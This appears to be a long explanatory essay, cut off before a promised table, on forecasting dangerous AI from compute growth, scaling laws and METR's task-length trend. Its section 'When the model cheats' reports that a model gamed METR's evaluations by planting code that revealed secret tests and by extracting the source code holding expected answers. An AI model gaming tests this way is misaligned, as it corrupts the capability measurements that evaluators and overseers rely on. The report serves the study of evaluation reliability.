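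Researchers still disagree about the rate of algorithmic progress. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects three estimates that put the halving time at six to eight months, or roughly three- to fourfold progress a year. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky founded, estimates 16- to 60-fold progress a year for 2023 to 2025. That analysis measures how fast the training compute needed to match an existing level falls, and it includes improvements made after the main training. Matching a level may be easier than reaching it first, because later developers can learn from earlier models, so the higher estimate should not simply replace the 3.0 in the table. A forecaster who did replace it would get growth in effective compute of at least 58 times a year.

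### What happens at a given height

The retrospective's growth rates allow a rough comparison of current AI with Cotra's thresholds. Training GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ operations. Six and a half years of growth at 10.7 times a year multiplies that by about five million, to roughly 10³⁰ operations at 2020 efficiency in late 2026. That is Cotra's short-horizon threshold, to which she gave 20% of the weight, and it is far above the raw lifetime figure of 10²⁴.

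AI has become very useful at this level, but it has not transformed the world on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six models on real tasks from its staff's work, and none met its standard for an employee, according to *Our latest work*. The tasks came from one organisation, and a model could transform the economy without doing them well, but the results still show that passing a biological threshold doesn't give a model the abilities of a human worker.

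The website for Yudkowsky's 2025 book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, restates the objection without relying on biology. Its page *Can we use past progress to extrapolate when we'll build smarter-than-human AI?* accepts that extending a steady line for another year or two often works, but argues that people usually want to know what will happen when the line reaches a given height. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, falls in a fairly straight line, but nobody could have used it to work out in advance how well a model would play chess. Similarly, nobody knows which height on any graph corresponds to the ability to kill everyone. Developers find out what a model can do by building and running it.

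The strongest objection to predicting a dangerous date from computing power alone is that it requires knowing the threshold, and this applies equally to a reassuring date. Someone who says that AI is safe until training runs reach 10³³ operations is also claiming to know the threshold. Cotra was more honest in giving a wide range than she would have been in giving a single level, but the range came from her six comparisons. It accounts for a threshold outside all of them only through the 10% probability she set aside for higher values.

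The faster compute grows, the less uncertainty about the threshold affects the predicted date. At 10.7 times a year, effective compute grows tenfold in just under a year, so even the 10¹⁷-fold gap between the compute estimated for a human lifetime and for all of evolution would take only about 17 years to cross. This holds only as long as people can keep paying for the growth and supplying the chips and electricity it needs.

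### Money, electricity and chips

The largest training runs have been growing 3.6-fold a year. Epoch AI reports that the computing capacity of AI chips grew 2.6-fold in the latest year, while spending on computing grows about fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Anthropic's spending rose from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, an annual rate of close to $40 billion.

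These rates can't all continue for long. If a training run grows 3.6-fold a year while the supply of chips grows 2.6-fold, its share of the supply rises about 1.4-fold a year. Anthropic can increase its spending faster than the industry expands capacity only by buying chips that others would have used or by paying more for them. If it grew fourfold each year, spending of $40 billion a year would pass 1% of American national income (about $320 billion) in a year and a half, and all of it in less than five years.

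To see which limit comes first, suppose that the largest run uses a data centre the size of Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch AI lists it as the world's largest AI data centre and, in September 2026, put its power at about 946 megawatts. AI data centres have recently cost about $45 billion per gigawatt, mostly for chips. Suppose also that each year's new chips do 1.4 times as many operations per dollar and per watt, roughly the recent rate. Increasing computation 3.6 times a year then requires 2.6 times as much money and electricity each year. Finally, assume that the largest run now uses 3% of the world's chip capacity.

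| | Late 2026 | Growth per year | Assumed limit | Year reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the data centre | $45 billion | 2.6 times | $320 billion (1% of US income) | 2028 |
| Electrical power | 0.95 gigawatts | 2.6 times | 50 gigawatts (a tenth of US use) | 2031 |
| Share of the world's AI chips | 3% | 1.4 times | 20% | 2032 |

On these assumptions, money runs short before chips, but the order may be different because the 3% share is a guess. If the largest run already uses 10% of the world's chips, it reaches 20% in about two years, and chips become scarce at about the same time as money. A training run occupies a data centre for only a few months, but somebody has to pay for the whole building before the run can start.

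The limit on money is also the most flexible of the three, because the same data centre can serve paying customers, so what a company can afford depends on how much its AI earns. For comparison, Alexander puts the Manhattan Project's peak cost at about 0.5% of American national income. The limit on electricity is harder to raise, because power stations and transmission lines take years to build. On this path the run would need about 17 gigawatts in late 2029 and 43 a year later. The increase of 26 gigawatts is about half of the generating capacity the United States added in 2025, and much of that new capacity was solar panels and batteries, which do not supply their full power around the clock. Companies could spread a run over several sites or countries, which would make it easier to connect to the grid but would not reduce the total demand.

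Epoch AI examined limits on power, chips and data in a report that Google DeepMind commissioned, and judged that developers could probably overcome each of them up to 2030. The table is mostly consistent with this, since only the spending limit would be reached before then, and investors might decide to exceed it. Continuing at the same rate after 2030 would require reorganising both the power and chip industries.

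Slower growth in computing power would probably slow progress in algorithms too. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) assumes that researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, which need computing power. It also assumes that AI does not speed up its own development through software alone, which the paper calls contestable.

The next table shows how much this could matter. It starts from 10³⁰ operations in late 2026 and gives the years when effective compute reaches three of Cotra's thresholds. In both slowdown scenarios, spending stops growing in late 2028, and computation then grows only as fast as chips improve, by 1.4 times a year. In the second, algorithmic progress also slows to 1.3 times a year, as Cotra originally assumed.

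| Threshold | Growth continues | Spending levels off | Algorithms slow as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10³³ (medium horizon) | 2029 | 2030 | 2032 |
| 10³⁶ (long horizon) | 2032 | 2035 | 2044 |
| 10⁴¹ (evolution) | 2037 | 2043 | 2063 |

If growth continues, the dates for all three thresholds fall within eight years of one another, and a forecaster hardly needs to know which threshold is right. If both kinds of progress slow down, the dates spread over three decades, and the forecast depends almost entirely on the true threshold, which nobody has measured. A slowdown soon would make little difference to the date if that threshold is close.

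The starting point is also uncertain. The leading AI companies have not published the training compute of their closed 2026 models, and no public estimates exist to replace the extrapolation to 10³⁰. If that figure is ten times too high, the dates in the first column should be about a year later, and those in the last column up to four years later.

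## Scaling laws: from computing power to error to ability

Cotra used a scaling law to help estimate that training a brain-sized model would take 10³⁰ operations. A scaling law is a fitted power law that links an AI model's error to its size, data or training compute. Researchers usually plot scaling laws on log-log axes, neither of which shows time. A developer can read off how far the error should fall for a given increase in computation. To predict when a model will have a particular ability, a forecaster must also forecast how fast computation will grow and know what a model with a given error can do.

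### Error and its floor

A language model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Its error on each prediction is −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. If p is 1/2, the error is 0.69, and if p is 1/10, it is 2.30. Researchers call the average error over a large body of text the loss.

Even a perfect model would have some loss, because nobody can be certain how a sentence will continue. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, therefore gave the loss L a constant term:

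L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the error that no model can remove, the second term is the error added by the model's finite size, and the third is the error added by finite data. Fitting the formula to more than 400 models gave E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.339 and β = 0.285. A perfect predictor would have a loss of 1.69 if it always faced about 5.4 equally likely tokens.

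If a developer divides compute well between model size and data, the formula reduces to L = E + kC^−γ, where C is training compute. The loss above the floor E follows a power law, so it forms a straight line on log-log axes, but the total loss curves and flattens as it approaches E.

The curve is hard to see over a short range. In the table, the floor is 1.7 and the rest of the loss falls by 30% for every tenfold increase in compute, which corresponds to γ = 0.155. The last column extends a straight line through the first and third points.

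| Compute | Loss | Straight line without a floor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.40 | 3.40 |
| 10 | 2.89 | 2.93 |
| 100 | 2.53 | 2.53 |
| 10,000 | 2.11 | 1.89 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.90 | 1.41 |

The line is off by only 1.5% at the second point, but at a million times the starting compute it predicts a loss below the floor, which is impossible. Its slope is also less than half the true γ.

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) fitted lines without a floor to the losses of models with up to 1.5 billion parameters, and found that loss fell as the 0.057 power of compute. Hoffmann and colleagues' formula implies an exponent of 0.155. In *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, Pearce and Song (2024) looked for the source of the difference by generating artificial training curves from Hoffmann's formula. They got exponents of 0.066 to 0.069 when they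 used only models as small as Kaplan's, counted parameters as Kaplan had, and left out the floor.

Real data show the same effect. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) fitted curves with and without a floor to the losses of six Pythia language models. Leaving out the floor changed the exponent by a factor of nearly two and increased the squared error of the fit almost tenfold.

But including a floor means estimating it, which is hard for the same reason that an S-curve's limit is hard to estimate from early data. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) reports exponents from 0.048 to 0.074 for one set of results, depending on how high a floor the fit allowed.

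Kaplan and colleagues saw no bend in their data but wrote that the trends had to level off eventually. They found that their own lines contradicted each other beyond about 10²⁴ operations, where the line for compute would predict a lower loss than the line for data allowed. They thought this might be roughly where such models reach their best possible performance, though they said the numbers could be ten times too high or too low. Models have kept improving as developers have used far more compute than that, partly because they stopped following Kaplan's advice about data.

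### One question, two slopes

Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so C ≈ 6ND. With a fixed budget, a larger model must learn from less text. Both teams concluded that the best model size grows with the budget as a power law, N ∝ Cᵃ. Kaplan and colleagues estimated the exponent a at 0.73, while Hoffmann and colleagues got 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46 from three different methods.

| For 1,000 times more compute | Parameters | Training tokens |
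|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues (a = 0.73) | 155 times more | 6.5 times more |
| Hoffmann and colleagues (a = 0.50) | 32 times more | 32 times more |

Hoffmann's third method derives the exponent a from the loss formula. If a developer adds parameters and removes tokens to stay within budget, A/N^α falls and B/D^β rises. The loss is lowest when αA/N^α = βB/D^β, and combining this with C ≈ 6ND gives a = β/(α + β), or 0.46.

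Kaplan and colleagues had concluded that "big models may be more important than big data", and developers acted on it. DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion parameters and Megatron-Turing NLG, from Microsoft and Nvidia, had 530 billion, but both were trained on roughly 300 billion tokens, about as many as the much smaller GPT-3.

Hoffmann and colleagues tested their slope by training a model called Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher but a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the text. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, while Gopher scored 60.0%. Chinchilla also beat 63.4%, the average prediction of 73 forecasters for the best model of June 2023. This is better evidence than most trend lines have, because the team made a prediction and then ran an expensive experiment that could have refuted it. However, the team acknowledged that the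 test compared only one pair of large models.

Forecasts like Cotra's depend heavily on the choice of slope. On Kaplan's line, a model with 10¹⁵ parameters, the size in her brain comparison, is the best use of about 10²⁸ operations. Under Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, training a model of that size takes about 10³² operations. If the computing power used in the largest training runs grows 3.6-fold a year, it would reach the second figure about seven years after the first.

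### What changed the slope

Hoffmann and colleagues suspected that the cause was the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model. Developers usually lower it during a run. Kaplan's team had used the same long schedule for lowering it in every run, so shorter runs ended before the rate had come down.

Porian, Wortsman and colleagues checked this with more than 900 training runs in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024). They first copied Kaplan's set-up, then corrected one detail after another. The table gives their results on one of two datasets, and the growth in model size that each exponent implies for 1,000 times more compute.

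| Set-up | Exponent a | Growth in best model size |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of Kaplan's | 0.835 | 320 times |
| Last layer's computation counted | 0.706 | 131 times |
| Shorter warm-up | 0.602 | 64 times |
| Learning-rate schedule matched to each run | 0.571 | 52 times |
| Batch size and other settings tuned for each model size | 0.497 | 31 times |

(The first exponent is above 0.73 because Kaplan's team had already made a rough correction for batch size, the amount of text a model processes before each update. Without it they got 0.88.)

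A model's last layer turns its internal numbers into a probability for each token in the vocabulary. Leaving this layer out understates the computation by about 10% for the larger models in the study and 90% for the smallest. Kaplan's warm-up, the period at the start of training when the learning rate rises from zero, lasted about 1.6 billion tokens for every model. That was longer than the best total run for some small models, so small models appeared to need more text than they did. Matching the learning-rate schedule, which Hoffmann and colleagues had suspected of causing the discrepancy, moved the exponent by only 0.03. The final set-up reached an exponent of 0.497 without lowering the learning rate during training.

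All five lines in the table accounted for at least 99.3% of the variation. Even so, following the first line would have led a developer to build a model ten times too large after a thousandfold increase in compute.

Pearce and Song reached a similar conclusion mostly by algebra. Kaplan's team had not counted the embedding parameters, a table of numbers that represents the vocabulary. By Pearce and Song's formula, this table makes up half of a model with 20 million parameters and about 0.3% of one with 70 billion. They also trained five tiny models, and got an exponent of 0.49 with the table counted and 0.74 without it. The way of counting hardly matters at the sizes that interest forecasters, but it matters a lot for the small models on which Kaplan's team measured the slope before extending the line.

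*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still gives the older explanation, that Kaplan's result came from fitting the early, unfinished stages of training. It also notes that Chinchilla's ratio is best only for training. Developers now deliberately train small models on far more text than the ratio prescribes, because small models are cheaper to run.

### How far the corrected lines reach

Hoffmann's own fit contained mistakes. Its third method gave a range for the exponent of only 0.454 to 0.455. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) calculated that intervals this narrow would require over 600,000 experiments, while Hoffmann's team had probably run fewer than 500. The fitting program had stopped too early, and Hoffmann's paper had rounded the parameters too much. For example, it printed β as 0.28 instead of 0.285, which raises the third term of Chinchilla's loss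 by about 15%. After Besiroglu's team refitted it, the third method agreed with the other two.

Short extrapolations can be very accurate. Porian and colleagues used their corrected law to choose the size and settings of one more model. They trained it with about three times the compute of the largest runs in the fit, and its loss matched the predicted trend.

Long extrapolations are much less certain. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) took four published sets of training results and searched for every version of the formula that matched the data at least as well as the standard fit. When they extended these versions to 300 times the largest compute in the data, the most and least optimistic estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146. With the compute used in training runs growing 3.6-fold a year, that is a difference of two to four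 years in a forecast about four and a half years ahead. Better curve-fitting programs would narrow some of these ranges, but in an artificial example, two fits within 1% of the best possible still differed by a factor of 75.

Published studies often make this hard to check. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025) surveyed more than 50 papers on scaling laws and found that many omitted details needed to reproduce their results.

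### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

Any danger comes from a model's abilities, not from its low loss. Kaplan and colleagues warned that smooth improvements in loss "may hide seemingly qualitative changes in capability", and two years later Jason Wei and colleagues collected apparent examples in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022). They defined an emergent ability as one that small models lack and large models have, and argued that nobody could predict such an ability by extending the results of small models. On a typical plot, accuracy stays near the level of guessing while compute grows by several factors of ten, then rises sharply.

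In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied that the scoring often creates the jump. Many tests give no credit for an answer unless every character is right. When Schaeffer's team scored arithmetic by how many characters were wrong, performance improved gradually as GPT-3 models got larger. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the creators of BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, had also seen sudden leaps disappear when scoring gave partial credit.

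For example, suppose a task takes 50 steps, a single mistake ruins it, and mistakes are independent. A model that gets each step right with probability p then completes the task with probability p⁵⁰. In the table, the chance of a mistake starts at 20% per step and halves each time training compute grows tenfold.

| Training compute | Accuracy per step | Success on 50 steps | Average steps before the first mistake |
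|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 0.001% | 4 |
| 10 | 90% | 0.5% | 9 |
| 100 | 95% | 7.7% | 19 |
| 1,000 | 97.5% | 28% | 39 |
| 10,000 | 98.75% | 53% | 79 |
| 100,000 | 99.4% | 73% | 159 |

A researcher who gave each model 100 of these tasks would probably see no successes from the first two models, then about 8, 28 and 53 from the next three. The ability would seem to appear suddenly, but the researcher could have predicted the fifth model's 53% success rate by measuring how often the first three models got single steps right.

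Schaeffer's argument therefore holds for many of the jumps, but forecasters can use it only if they can measure performance finely enough and have a good estimate of how many steps the real task has. If the task needed 200 steps, the model that gets 98.75% of steps right would succeed 8% of the time instead of 53%. Reaching 53% would require 100 times more compute, or about three and a half years of growth at the recent rate.

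Wei and colleagues were also right that abilities can jump suddenly. If one failed step stops a 50-step cyberattack, the attacker gets no credit for the other 49, so the all-or-nothing score measures the danger. A rise in that score from 0.5% to 28% is a real change in what the model can do, even though its accuracy on each step improved smoothly.

According to *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), carefully chosen metrics reduce irregular behaviour but do not eliminate it. On some tasks larger models do worse, and on others performance falls and then recovers as models grow.

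### How often a task follows the curve

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reanalysed existing data to find how often researchers could predict a model's performance on a task from its loss. The relation closely fitted a simple linear law in only 39% of cases. Apparently harmless changes to the experiment could change the trend completely.

The other 61% may still be predictable, since a different curve might fit them. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a neural network trained to forecast accuracy from the records of publicly available models. On 66 tasks, its forecasts were off by 1.99% on average, compared with 3.56% for S-curves fitted to the loss. But the network needs earlier accuracy results on a task, so it cannot forecast an ability that nobody has begun to test.

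The loss is a poor guide to particular abilities, partly because it averages over all text. Suppose the digits in answers to sums make up one token in 10,000, and the probability a model gives the correct digit rises from 1/10 to 1. Its average loss falls by only 0.0002. Even broad improvements look small in the loss. Hoffmann's formula puts Gopher's loss at 1.97 and Chinchilla's at 1.92, a difference of about 2%, yet Chinchilla did better in 51 of the 57 MMLU subjects.

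Prediction works better when researchers keep more things fixed. *Small-Scale Experiments* reports a finding by Mayilvahanan and colleagues that models trained on the same data have matching abilities when they have the same loss, even if they differ in size and design. The need for the same data is a serious limitation for forecasters, because developers change the data from one generation of models to the next. Each change can alter the relation between loss and ability, even if the relation between compute and loss stays perfectly regular.

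### Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

All these laws describe pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers now also rely heavily on reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers, and they let models reason at length before answering. Either method can improve a model's results without changing its pretraining loss.

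When OpenAI announced its reasoning model o1 in September 2024, it published two charts showing accuracy on the AIME, a mathematics competition for American high-school students, against the compute spent on reinforcement learning and on answering. In both, accuracy rose in a roughly straight line on a logarithmic compute axis, so each doubling of compute added a similar number of percentage points. Accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so the line must eventually flatten. OpenAI left the numbers off the compute axes, so outsiders could not calculate the slope. It reported that o1 solved 74% of the problems with one attempt at each, and 83% when it took the most common answer from 64 attempts.

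Extra attempts can substitute for much more training. In the 50-step example, the model with 100 units of training compute succeeds 7.7% of the time. Given ten attempts, it succeeds at least once 55% of the time, slightly more often than a model with 100 times more training compute succeeds in a single attempt. This advantage requires that the model or its user can recognise a success. It disappears when a failure cannot be undone, for instance when a first failed attack alerts the victim.

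A single curve of ability against training compute leaves out more than it used to. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) cites evidence that accuracy often follows a simple power law in compute under controlled conditions. It also cites studies in which training after pretraining produced large differences between models that used similar amounts of compute. Some of the regularity may also be artificial, because training models on the test tasks or similar ones can make their performance look more predictable.

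## Task-length curves and forecasts of dangerous AI in 2025 and 2026

Scaling laws predict a model's error, which doesn't directly show what the model can do. METR, a research non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, instead plots an ability directly against time. Its semi-log chart shows the length of tasks that AI models can complete against the models' release dates. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes a Google DeepMind engineer who called the benchmark "many people's first introduction to the case that AI will be a big deal". Forecasters now extend METR's trend line more often than any other to predict dangerous AI, and Adams's four premises apply to it as they did to coal.

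### From timed tasks to a trend line

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) started with 170 tasks, mostly in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity. One short task is to identify which of four files is a shell script, which takes a person about three seconds. One of the harder tasks is to make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster, which takes eight hours.

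Skilled professionals hired for the study did most of the tasks, making over 800 timed attempts that took 2,529 hours in total. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. On the longer tasks, only 286 of 558 attempts succeeded. Researchers estimated the lengths of 21 tasks for which they had no human times.

Each AI model then attempted each task about eight times, and a program scored every attempt as a success or a failure. For each model the team fitted a curve of the form

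p/(1 − p) = (h/t)^β

where p is the model's chance of success on a task that takes people a time t, and h and β are numbers chosen to fit the model's results. When t equals h, the odds are even. METR calls h the model's 50% time horizon. The odds of success are a power law in task length, and β sets how quickly they fall. A model with a horizon of one hour that succeeds on 80% of 12-minute tasks should, by this formula, succeed on 36% of two-hour tasks and 14% of eight-hour tasks.

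The horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an AI can do, though people often misread it as the time an AI can work unattended. Models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. Success also varies among tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean a 50% chance of success on every two-hour task. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

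The last step is to fit a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon against release date. Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon had doubled every 207 days since 2019, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 2 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
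| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2.3 hours (first set of tasks) or 3.6 hours (second set) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | about 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | spring 2026 | at least 16 hours |

The horizon grew 180-fold from GPT-4 to Opus 4.6 in just under three years, doubling every 141 days, which is faster than the original trend line predicted. In January 2026, METR (2026) published results from a larger set of tasks, called Time Horizon 1.1, which gave a doubling time of 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024.

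Over two years, these three numbers imply growth of about 12, 48 and 300 times. The table extends each trend from the 12 hours of Opus 4.6 to a working week, month and year. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) uses the same lengths and makes similar extrapolations.

| Doubling time | Growth in two years | Week (40 hours) | Month (167 hours) | Year (2,000 hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 207 days | 12 times | early 2027 | spring 2028 | spring 2030 |
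| 131 days | 48 times | September 2026 | June 2027 | autumn 2028 |
| 89 days | 300 times | July 2026 | January 2027 | November 2027 |

Kwa and colleagues estimated that models would reach the one-month horizon between mid-2028 and mid-2031. Even the slowest trend line in the table now reaches it slightly before mid-2028, because recent models were far above the old trend.

The starting point is also uncertain, since the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. At a doubling time of 89 days, every date in the last row moves three and a half months later if the trend starts from the bottom of that interval, and about seven months earlier if it starts from the top.

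Forecasters who knew all this were still surprised. Ajeya Cotra, who had used computing power to forecast transformative AI in 2052 and has since joined METR, predicted on 14 January 2026 that the horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) explains that the long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours and that she added some for a possible acceleration. Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours within weeks. By March she thought her forecast was much too conservative, though she didn't take the 12-hour figure literally.

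### How much of the slope is in the tasks

Premise 1 is that the data follow the line, and they do so closely. METR reported that the line accounted for 98% of the variation in the original data. But a close fit is weak evidence, as the scaling laws showed, and each point on this plot is itself the result of a fit.

Kwa and colleagues had more confidence in the slope than in any single model's horizon. Tasks that take people equally long can differ widely in how hard they are for AI, so a test set that happens to contain tasks easy for AI raises every model's horizon together. An error like that shifts the whole line up or down without changing its slope.

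The second set of tasks made the trend line steeper. On the first set, the November 2023 version of GPT-4 had a horizon of 9 minutes and GPT-5 had one of 137 minutes. On the second, their horizons were 4 minutes and 214 minutes. Measured growth between the same two models rose from 15-fold to more than 50-fold, which shortens the doubling time from about 160 days to about 110. Some of the difference between 207 and 89 days is therefore due to the tasks, although the large jump from GPT-5 to Opus 4.6 was measured entirely on the second set.

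The new set has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14, but METR has timed people on only five of them and estimated the times for the rest. These estimates matter most for the newest models, whose horizons fall in this range. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable, and in its February 2026 progress report it already described the set as nearly saturated.

*How to game the METR plot* shows how a few tasks can determine a model's horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on roughly 60% of the tasks that take one to two hours, yet METR gave it a horizon of 59 minutes. Its failure on every task between two and four hours pulled the fitted curve below its actual results on shorter tasks. The post objects to drawing conclusions about AI timelines, or about America's lead over China, from 14 samples.

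Errors in the analysis have mattered less. In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its regularization, a penalty that keeps a fitted curve from taking extreme values. The correction lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20% and those of older models by less. A 20% cut is about a third of a doubling, so at the fastest doubling rate it delays a forecast date by one month.

The choice of whose working time to measure makes a larger difference. When Kwa and colleagues tried tasks from METR's own software projects, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. The models' results matched the contractors' times. A one-hour horizon based on contractors' times would be between 3 and 12 minutes if based on maintainers' times. METR advises readers to think of a two-hour task as two hours' work for a new hire or a freelancer.

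### Half the time or four times in five

Many forecasters prefer the horizon at 80% success because nobody would employ a person who failed half their tasks. In the 2025 data, this horizon was 4 to 6 times shorter than the 50% horizon but doubled at nearly the same rate, every 204 days. Using the 80% horizon therefore delayed each forecast date by a fixed amount, about 16 months for a fivefold difference.

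*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) explores the idea behind the 50-step example, that an agent is equally likely to make a fatal mistake in every minute of a task. Its success rate would then have a half-life, halving with each fixed increase in task length. The 80% horizon would be 32% as long as the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon would be 1/69 as long. Real models have shorter 80% horizons than this, because they fail some short tasks for reasons unrelated to length.

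The gap between the two horizons has since widened. METR's first figures for Opus 4.6, before the March correction, were 14.5 hours at 50% and 63 minutes at 80%, a 14-fold difference. The fitted curve for that model is much flatter than the earlier ones, which could mean that the model does well on hard tasks but fails some easier ones, or that there are too few long tasks to determine the slope. At the old rate of growth, a forecaster who assumes the 80% line runs parallel to the 50% line would predict 80% horizons about ten months too early.

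Other definitions of the horizon change the slope itself. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* notes that people also fail more often on longer tasks, and defines the horizon as the longest task at which a model is at least as reliable as a person. This horizon doubles every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for the usual one over the same period. At these rates, the usual horizon grows 12-fold in two years and this one grows 6,000-fold. It grows so fast because it is the task length at which the falling reliability curves for AI and people cross. When the two curves are nearly parallel, a small improvement in AI moves the crossing a long way. Extending this trend soon gives absurd task lengths, but the comparison with human reliability is reasonable.

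### When the model cheats

In June 2026 METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that the model's horizon depended heavily on how METR treated cheating. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same tools. In some tasks its trial submissions contained hidden code that revealed the secret tests, and in another it extracted the source code containing the expected answer.

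Suppose a model attempts twenty 16-hour tasks, solves eight honestly, cheats on six and fails six. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success and 57% if the evaluator drops those attempts. Its horizon is below 16 hours under the first rule and above 16 hours under the other two. Counting cheating as failure may understate what the model could do if it tried honestly. It also leaves out the ability to find holes in a test, which someone worried about danger would want to measure. METR added that a model's instructions can also affect how often it cheats.

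Older models had fewer opportunities to find such loopholes, so the problem mostly affects the last few points on the line, as do the shortage of long tasks and the lack of human completion times. METR can measure these points least well, but they determine where an extension of the line goes.

METR first responded by building longer tasks. On 20 November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the new set includes tasks far longer than the old ones and some that are more open-ended. Some abilities are still improving exponentially, but the models are still weaker at work that needs judgment than at programming.

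### The Wharton curve

Critics challenged premise 2, that the line will continue, from both directions. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026), Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued that growth might already be slowing. They fitted an S-curve to METR's horizons for 15 leading models, the latest being GPT-5.1-Codex-Max from November 2025. The curve's midpoint, where growth stops speeding up and starts to slow, fell on 6 June 2025, eight months before the paper appeared.

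METR had measured time horizons of 92 minutes for o3, released in April 2025, and 110 minutes for Grok 4, released in July. An S-curve reaches half its limit at its midpoint, so a midpoint between these two models implies a limit of a little over three hours. METR had already published a horizon of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 on 19 December, seven weeks before the paper appeared, but the paper's data did not include that model. Opus 4.6 then reached about 12 hours, and even the bottom of its confidence interval, 5.3 hours, is well above the implied limit. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* lists the paper first among slowdowns called too early.

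The S-curve fit went wrong partly because it minimised squared errors in minutes. METR fits its line to logarithms, so being wrong by a factor of two counts equally for GPT-2 and GPT-5. The S-curve's typical error was about 5 minutes, compared with 18 for METR's exponential, but 5 minutes is tiny for a model with a horizon of 160 minutes and more than the whole horizon of GPT-4. Nearly all the data from before 2024 can therefore have little effect on a curve fitted in minutes, and the remaining points form a short stretch that looks almost straight on ordinary axes.

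Ge and colleagues had a second model with a better argument behind it. They treated an AI system's ability as the product of two parts, the base model and the training in step-by-step reasoning that began with o1. Each part follows its own S-curve. When one levels off, the other can keep rising, so the product looks exponential for a while, as with the envelopes of propellers and jets. In their fit, the base model passed its midpoint in November 2024 and reasoning would do so in June 2026. The forecast stayed close to METR's exponential until July 2026 and then flattened, unless researchers found another advance as large as reasoning.

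That is a real forecast with a reason for its date, but METR's November results count against it because progress on programming tasks did not flatten. Someone could still defend the forecast by saying that another advance has arrived, but nobody specified beforehand what would count as one.

Epoch AI split the data in the same way and came to the opposite conclusion. It fitted several curves to four measures of ability and checked how well each predicted data not used to fit it, which Ge and colleagues could not do with their fits. On three of the measures, including METR's, progress had sped up since 2023. The best description was two separate straight lines, one for models without reasoning and another, two to three times steeper, for models with it. Both teams think that reasoning explains the recent speed, but they disagree about whether the faster pace will last, and the horizons alone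 are not enough to settle this.

Ge and colleagues had written that they wanted to show how fragile exponential forecasts were, not to offer a rigorous forecast of their own. They were partly right about the fragility. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's task length was 59 minutes in February 2025, and the published doubling time of 207 days gives about three hours for February 2026. Opus 4.6 reached four times that, so the exponential forecast also missed, but it was too low, whereas Ge and colleagues had feared it would be too high.

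### The AI 2027 curve

AI 2027, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in 2025 with Daniel Kokotajlo as its lead author, projected that the task lengths of AI programmers would grow faster than exponentially, so its curve bent upward on METR's semi-log plot. One argument for this curve is that an AI that could do anything a person can, given enough time, would have an infinite task-length horizon. If such an AI is possible, the horizon must at some point grow faster than any exponential.

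Forecasters usually draw such a curve by making each doubling take a fixed percentage less time than the last. Infinitely many doublings then fit into a finite period, as in von Foerster's population curve. The table shows what follows if the first doubling takes 130 days.

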